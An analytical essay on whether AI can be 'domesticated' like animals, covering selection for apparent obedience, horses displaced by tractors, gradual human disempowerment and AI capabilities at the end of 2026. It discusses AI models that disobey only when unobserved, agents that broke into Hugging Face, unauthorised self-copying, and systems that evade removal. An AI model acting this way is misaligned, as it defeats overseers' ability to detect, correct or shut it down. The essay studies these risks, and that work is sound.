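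In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry responds with the example of chess computers, which programmers have improved for decades and which now play far better than any person without having become harder to control. The example does show that ability need not bring a desire for control, but a chess program has no information about the person who might switch it off. Boudry and Friederich themselves report that many people expect developers to build systems with "situational awareness", meaning an understanding of what they are and how people train them, because such systems will be more powerful. Such a system could apply its intelligence to its developers as well as to its work.

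### Whether selection rewards obedience or its appearance

A breeder can select animals only by how obedient they seem. *Reply to Boudry* (Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, 2026) raises the same objection about AI: developers will have to judge complex systems by their outward behaviour, and so may miss rare but catastrophic failures. Suppose a system does something dangerous once in 100,000 tasks. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 percent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give it 10 million tasks a day, it will do something dangerous about 100 times a day.

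That calculation assumes the failures are random. Deliberate ones would be harder to catch. A developer might test 100 versions of a model, of which 80 obey, 15 disobey openly and 5 disobey only when they think nobody is checking. The tests would remove the 15 and leave 5 secretly disobedient versions among the remaining 85, raising their share from 5 to about 6 percent. The developer could retrain the 15 instead of discarding them, but whether that helped would depend on how many learned to obey and how many to avoid getting caught.

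Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI hiding its selfish aims must already have them, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair answer to Hendrycks, whose argument is about evolution. It is less effective against Russell's coffee robot example, because that robot could have a reason to deceive people without being selfish. Boudry and Friederich exclude that kind of argument from their paper.

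Boudry also doubts that today's language models really deceive people. He argues that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would say, just as it will declare its love in a romance. When a model behaves badly, its developer retrains it, which Boudry calls "domestication working as advertised". He made this argument before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. They too may have been continuing a familiar kind of story, but they actually broke in, and selection for obedience had not prevented it.

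Another dispute concerns who the breeders are. Anyone can copy and modify a model whose weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public. Müller and colleagues think this looks more like ecology than husbandry. Boudry answers that medieval dogs also had thousands of breeders with different tastes, and that this variety makes it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish. But one sufficiently dangerous breed would be enough to cause a disaster, and a breeder who wanted one could select for it.

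Both sides agree that AI reproducing without human control would be dangerous, and Müller and colleagues cite recent experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without authorisation. Attempts to wipe out such systems would favour those best at evading removal, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, with obedient AI helping to hunt down the rest. That is plausible if the obedient systems are at least as capable as the escaped ones and stay obedient.

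People could also lose control of AI's reproduction even if no AI system escaped. A report quoted in *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) predicts that human oversight of AI research would probably decline as AI did more of the work. If AI came to decide which new systems to develop, people would be like a kennel owner who let the dogs decide which puppies to keep. They would still own the systems but would no longer control which ones were developed.

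### Butler's prediction

The English novelist Samuel Butler described the reverse relationship in *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper. He noticed that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals, which is close to Boudry's starting point. But he expected machines to end up in charge and people to become to them "what the horse and the dog are to man".

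Butler thought people might be better off under the rule of machines. He expected machines to treat people kindly, as he believed people mostly treated their horses and dogs, because machines would need people to fuel, repair and build them. He saw that this protection would weaken if machines could reproduce by themselves, and he expected people to help them learn how. At the end of the letter he calls for the immediate destruction of every machine, and says that if this is impossible, people are already slaves. It is hard to tell how serious he was about any of this.

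His argument for kindness depends on need. The horses he used as an example later showed what can happen when the need ends.

### How horses lost their work

At first, machines increased the demand for horses. Railways, for instance, brought more goods to stations, and horses had to haul them the rest of the way. American farms had about 10 million horses in 1880 and nearly 20 million in 1910. A paper from the Hoover Institution treats this rise and the later collapse as a warning that people too could benefit from AI at first and then become obsolete.

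Farmers had about 246,000 tractors in 1920. By 1954 they had about 4.69 million tractors and 4.1 million horses and mules, according to census figures in Southeast AgNet (2026). The number of horses and mules on farms fell faster over time, by 44 percent between 1920 and 1940, another 46 percent in the 1940s, and more than 57 percent between 1950 and 1958. In total, it fell by about 87 percent in 38 years.

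The intelligence of horses and farmers did not change in those years, but farmers had found another source of power. By Emerson's rule, this reduced their dependence on horses, while the horses still depended on them for food. The horses had always obeyed people, so they lost no authority, but their owners no longer had their main reason to feed and breed them.

Some people still kept horses out of affection or for sport, but far fewer than had been kept for ploughing. American farms had about 3.6 million horses and ponies in 2012, according to the US Department of Agriculture. Another of the department's reports says that most places that keep such animals now have fewer than ten and keep them for personal use.

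### Whether people are like horses

Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that human labour would not become worthless even if AI could do everything people can. The usual argument for this is comparative advantage. Even if AI were better at every job, its lead would be smaller in some, and people could do those while AI did the rest. Many of Tabarrok's readers objected that horses must have had a comparative advantage too.

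Their objection is a good one, because comparative advantage guarantees that some useful work exists but not that it pays enough to live on. Suppose a horse's work is worth two dollars a day when a tractor is available, and its feed and stable cost three. The owner loses a dollar a day by keeping the horse, even if the work suits it. In the same way, if an AI can do a person's daily work for five dollars' worth of computing, an employer has little reason to pay the person more than five dollars.

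But people have protections that horses lacked. Horses could not own the tractors that replaced them, vote on farm policy or decide whether to have foals. Someone who loses a job to AI might still live on income from shares in the company that built it, or on a pension that voters demand. The horse case is therefore strong evidence that a useful species can lose its livelihood even if its intelligence doesn't change, but much weaker evidence about what happens to a species with property and votes.

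### Gradual disempowerment

Property and votes may themselves depend on people's work, which is the central claim of *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). The paper argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people deliberately influence them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. A less obvious reason is that these systems have never been able to run without people.

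In the United States, about 60 percent of national income goes to labour, and consumers account for about 70 percent of spending. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars, which has given them reasons to educate citizens and extend their rights. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse to shoot. If AI did these jobs, a government could neglect its citizens with much less harm to itself. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states funded by oil revenue, which need less from their citizens and tend to answer to them less.

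Citizens would have less leverage over their government if AI took over much of their work. Suppose 60 of every 100 dollars a government collects depend on its citizens' work. If half the citizens stop working, the government loses 30 dollars. If AI has taken over so much that only 6 dollars depend on citizens, the same strike costs the government 3 dollars, even though the strikers are just as clever, numerous and angry.

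As with Patel's automated firms, AI does not have to want power for this to happen. Governments face similar pressure, since a country that keeps people in charge of its army may fear a neighbour that has automated its own. Each decision to automate can be sensible for whoever makes it. Kulveit and colleagues think people might stay rich while making a shrinking share of economic decisions, which would leave them something like well-kept pets. In their worse scenario, AI outbids people for land and energy until many can no longer afford necessities.

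They also think the obvious remedies could move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxed AI companies and gave everyone an income, people could afford food, but they would depend on the government much more than it depended on them.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario overstates how much technology drives events. He says that Kulveit and colleagues include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out feedback that would slow it down, so society in their scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. People also act on what they expect. Customers who believe a bank is about to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, and people who expect AI to displace them may fight over it long before AI could do so. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology opens a door but people decide whether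 to walk through it.

Jedlička is right that the comparison with horses leaves out something important, because people can organise and horses could not. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and resist, but they answer that companies enriched by AI would use their money to influence politics and public opinion. The outcome may depend on timing. A strike is a serious threat while employers need the strikers, so resistance is more likely to work early, when the danger is still easy to dismiss.

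Norway was already a democracy when it found large amounts of oil in 1969, and it has remained one, which suggests that rights can survive when a government gets a new source of income. However, Norway still needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and police its streets. No country has yet been able to do without its citizens' work altogether, so it is unknown whether their rights would survive that change.

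### How an AI might treat weaker agents

If people came to depend on AI in this way, their welfare would rest largely on how it treated them. In *The Ultimate Test of Superintelligent AI Agents*, Bouneffouf, Riemer and Varshney (2025) propose judging this by how an AI treats agents less capable than itself. They call this the Shepherd Test, since a shepherd protects the flock but sometimes kills a sheep.

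The test gives an AI separate scores from 0 to 1 for how much it uses weaker agents for its own goals, controls them, cares for them without gaining anything, and values its own survival. To pass, an AI needs scores well above 0.5 for use, control and survival, and a moderate score for care.

Bouneffouf and colleagues say that an AI that passed their test would see the danger of "domesticating" humans and avoid it. Their formula does not support this, because an AI that farmed people efficiently and looked after their health could get the scores it needed. They also require the AI to give a moral justification for its behaviour, but none of the four scores measures that. The test makes more sense as a warning than as a certificate of safety, and they do describe the threshold it detects as potentially dangerous.

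One proposed test puts a household robot in charge of a robot vacuum cleaner, a faulty toy robot and a simulated pet that sometimes needs charging. The household robot's rewards depend only on how well the household runs, so researchers could see whether it helps the toy or leaves it broken. The result would be hard to interpret. It is not cruel to save electricity by switching off a toy that feels nothing, and researchers could infer little from it about how the robot would treat a person. People look after dogs and eat pigs, so even kindness to one weaker species is a poor guide to how another will be treated.

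### What AI systems control at the end of 2026

AI systems have some physical force, though people can still withdraw most of it. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that a humanoid robot running its models had packed car parts for Mercedes-Benz with 96 percent success in a trial. General-purpose language models are clumsier. Artificial Analysis found in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026) that the best one succeeded in 61 of 100 attempts with a simulated robot. Driverless cars are already much more common, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo's give more than half a million rides a week. But when California barred them from its freeways that month, the company stopped freeway rides nationwide.

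Some AI systems can also spend money. Fortune reported in December 2026 that OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, can buy things through accounts their users connect. An agent can use the money but doesn't own it, and the user can disconnect the account. The agent might still do a lot before anyone noticed, such as renting computers or paying someone to run an errand.

People own nearly everything that AI runs on. Jedlička points out that Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and a few other corporations control the leading AI research. Companies and governments own the chips and power stations. This alone gives most people little protection, because they do not personally own these assets and could lose leverage to those who do.

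AI systems do better than human experts at some cognitive work and worse at other work. Jaffe and Sherburn found in *TasteVal* (October 2026) that Claude Opus 5.5 got 2.3 times as much out of its computing budget as the best of 24 human experts when choosing experiments in AI research. But Epoch AI found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) that none of six recent models met the standard Epoch expects of its own staff on any of the tasks it tested. The *TasteVal* result matters for domestication because whoever chooses the experiments helps decide what the next generation of AI will be like.

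AI agents can also act together in large numbers without permission, as the evaluation organisation METR found in an investigation published in August 2026. The agents ran on computers that people owned and could turn off.

For now, AI depends on people for its existence, while people depend on AI mostly for convenience and for a growing share of their work. A company can shut down its AI systems if it is willing to lose the work they do, but that loss grows as the employees who used to do the work retire or forget how. A farmer who had sold his horses depended on his tractor in a similar way, except that the tractor could only break down, not withhold its work to bargain with him.
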